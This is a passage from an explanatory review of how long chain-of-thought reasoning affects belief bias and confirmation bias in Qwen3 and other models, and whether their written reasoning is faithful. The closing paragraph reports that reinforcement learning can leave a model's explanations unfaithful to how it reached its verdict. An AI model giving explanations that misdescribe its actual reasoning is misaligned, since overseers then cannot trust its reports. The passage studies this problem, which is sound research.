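Belief bias is small in many models trained to produce long reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested four such Qwen3 models. In the three smaller ones, chain of thought reduced the bias score from around 20 points to below 2, even though the prompt asked them to keep their thinking concise. In Qwen3-32B, the score was about 6 points with or without chain of thought. These models rarely give a biased verdict on a simple syllogism, so they have few occasions to rationalise one, but the low scores don't show whether they explain their remaining errors faithfully.

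There is some evidence that long reasoning contributes to the answer when it overcomes prior knowledge. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* describes two interventions on Qwen3-32B while it compared US states by population. Erasing the direction that encodes the familiar order made the model's direct answers from memory less accurate, but not its answers after reasoning. Removing 32 attention heads that read the relations given in the prompt had the opposite effect. The model's reasoning therefore depended on the information in the prompt, as a faithful explanation would require, but the experiment didn't test whether the written steps described the computation accurately.

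*DERELAB* (2026) found a similar benefit in defeasible reasoning, where new evidence can overturn a conclusion that normally holds. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but it was negligible in Qwen3-32B with extended thinking on one of the two reasoning types. Most models could correctly label the effect of new evidence and still give a biased verdict, so a correct statement in a model's output doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it.

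Longer reasoning doesn't reduce every bias. Kraishan tested seven models on 30 decision scenarios covering six biases other than belief bias. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and their bias did not reliably fall as they used more reasoning tokens. Reasoning helps more with belief bias, perhaps because a syllogism has a correct answer that the model can work out from the premises, whereas these scenarios ask for a judgement.

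Training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can also make its reasoning less faithful without lowering its accuracy, according to a finding from *RFEval* cited in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. Rewarding the correct verdict does not directly train a model to report how it reached that verdict. Developers who want to rely on a model's explanations would therefore have to test their faithfulness separately, even if the model's belief bias has almost disappeared.
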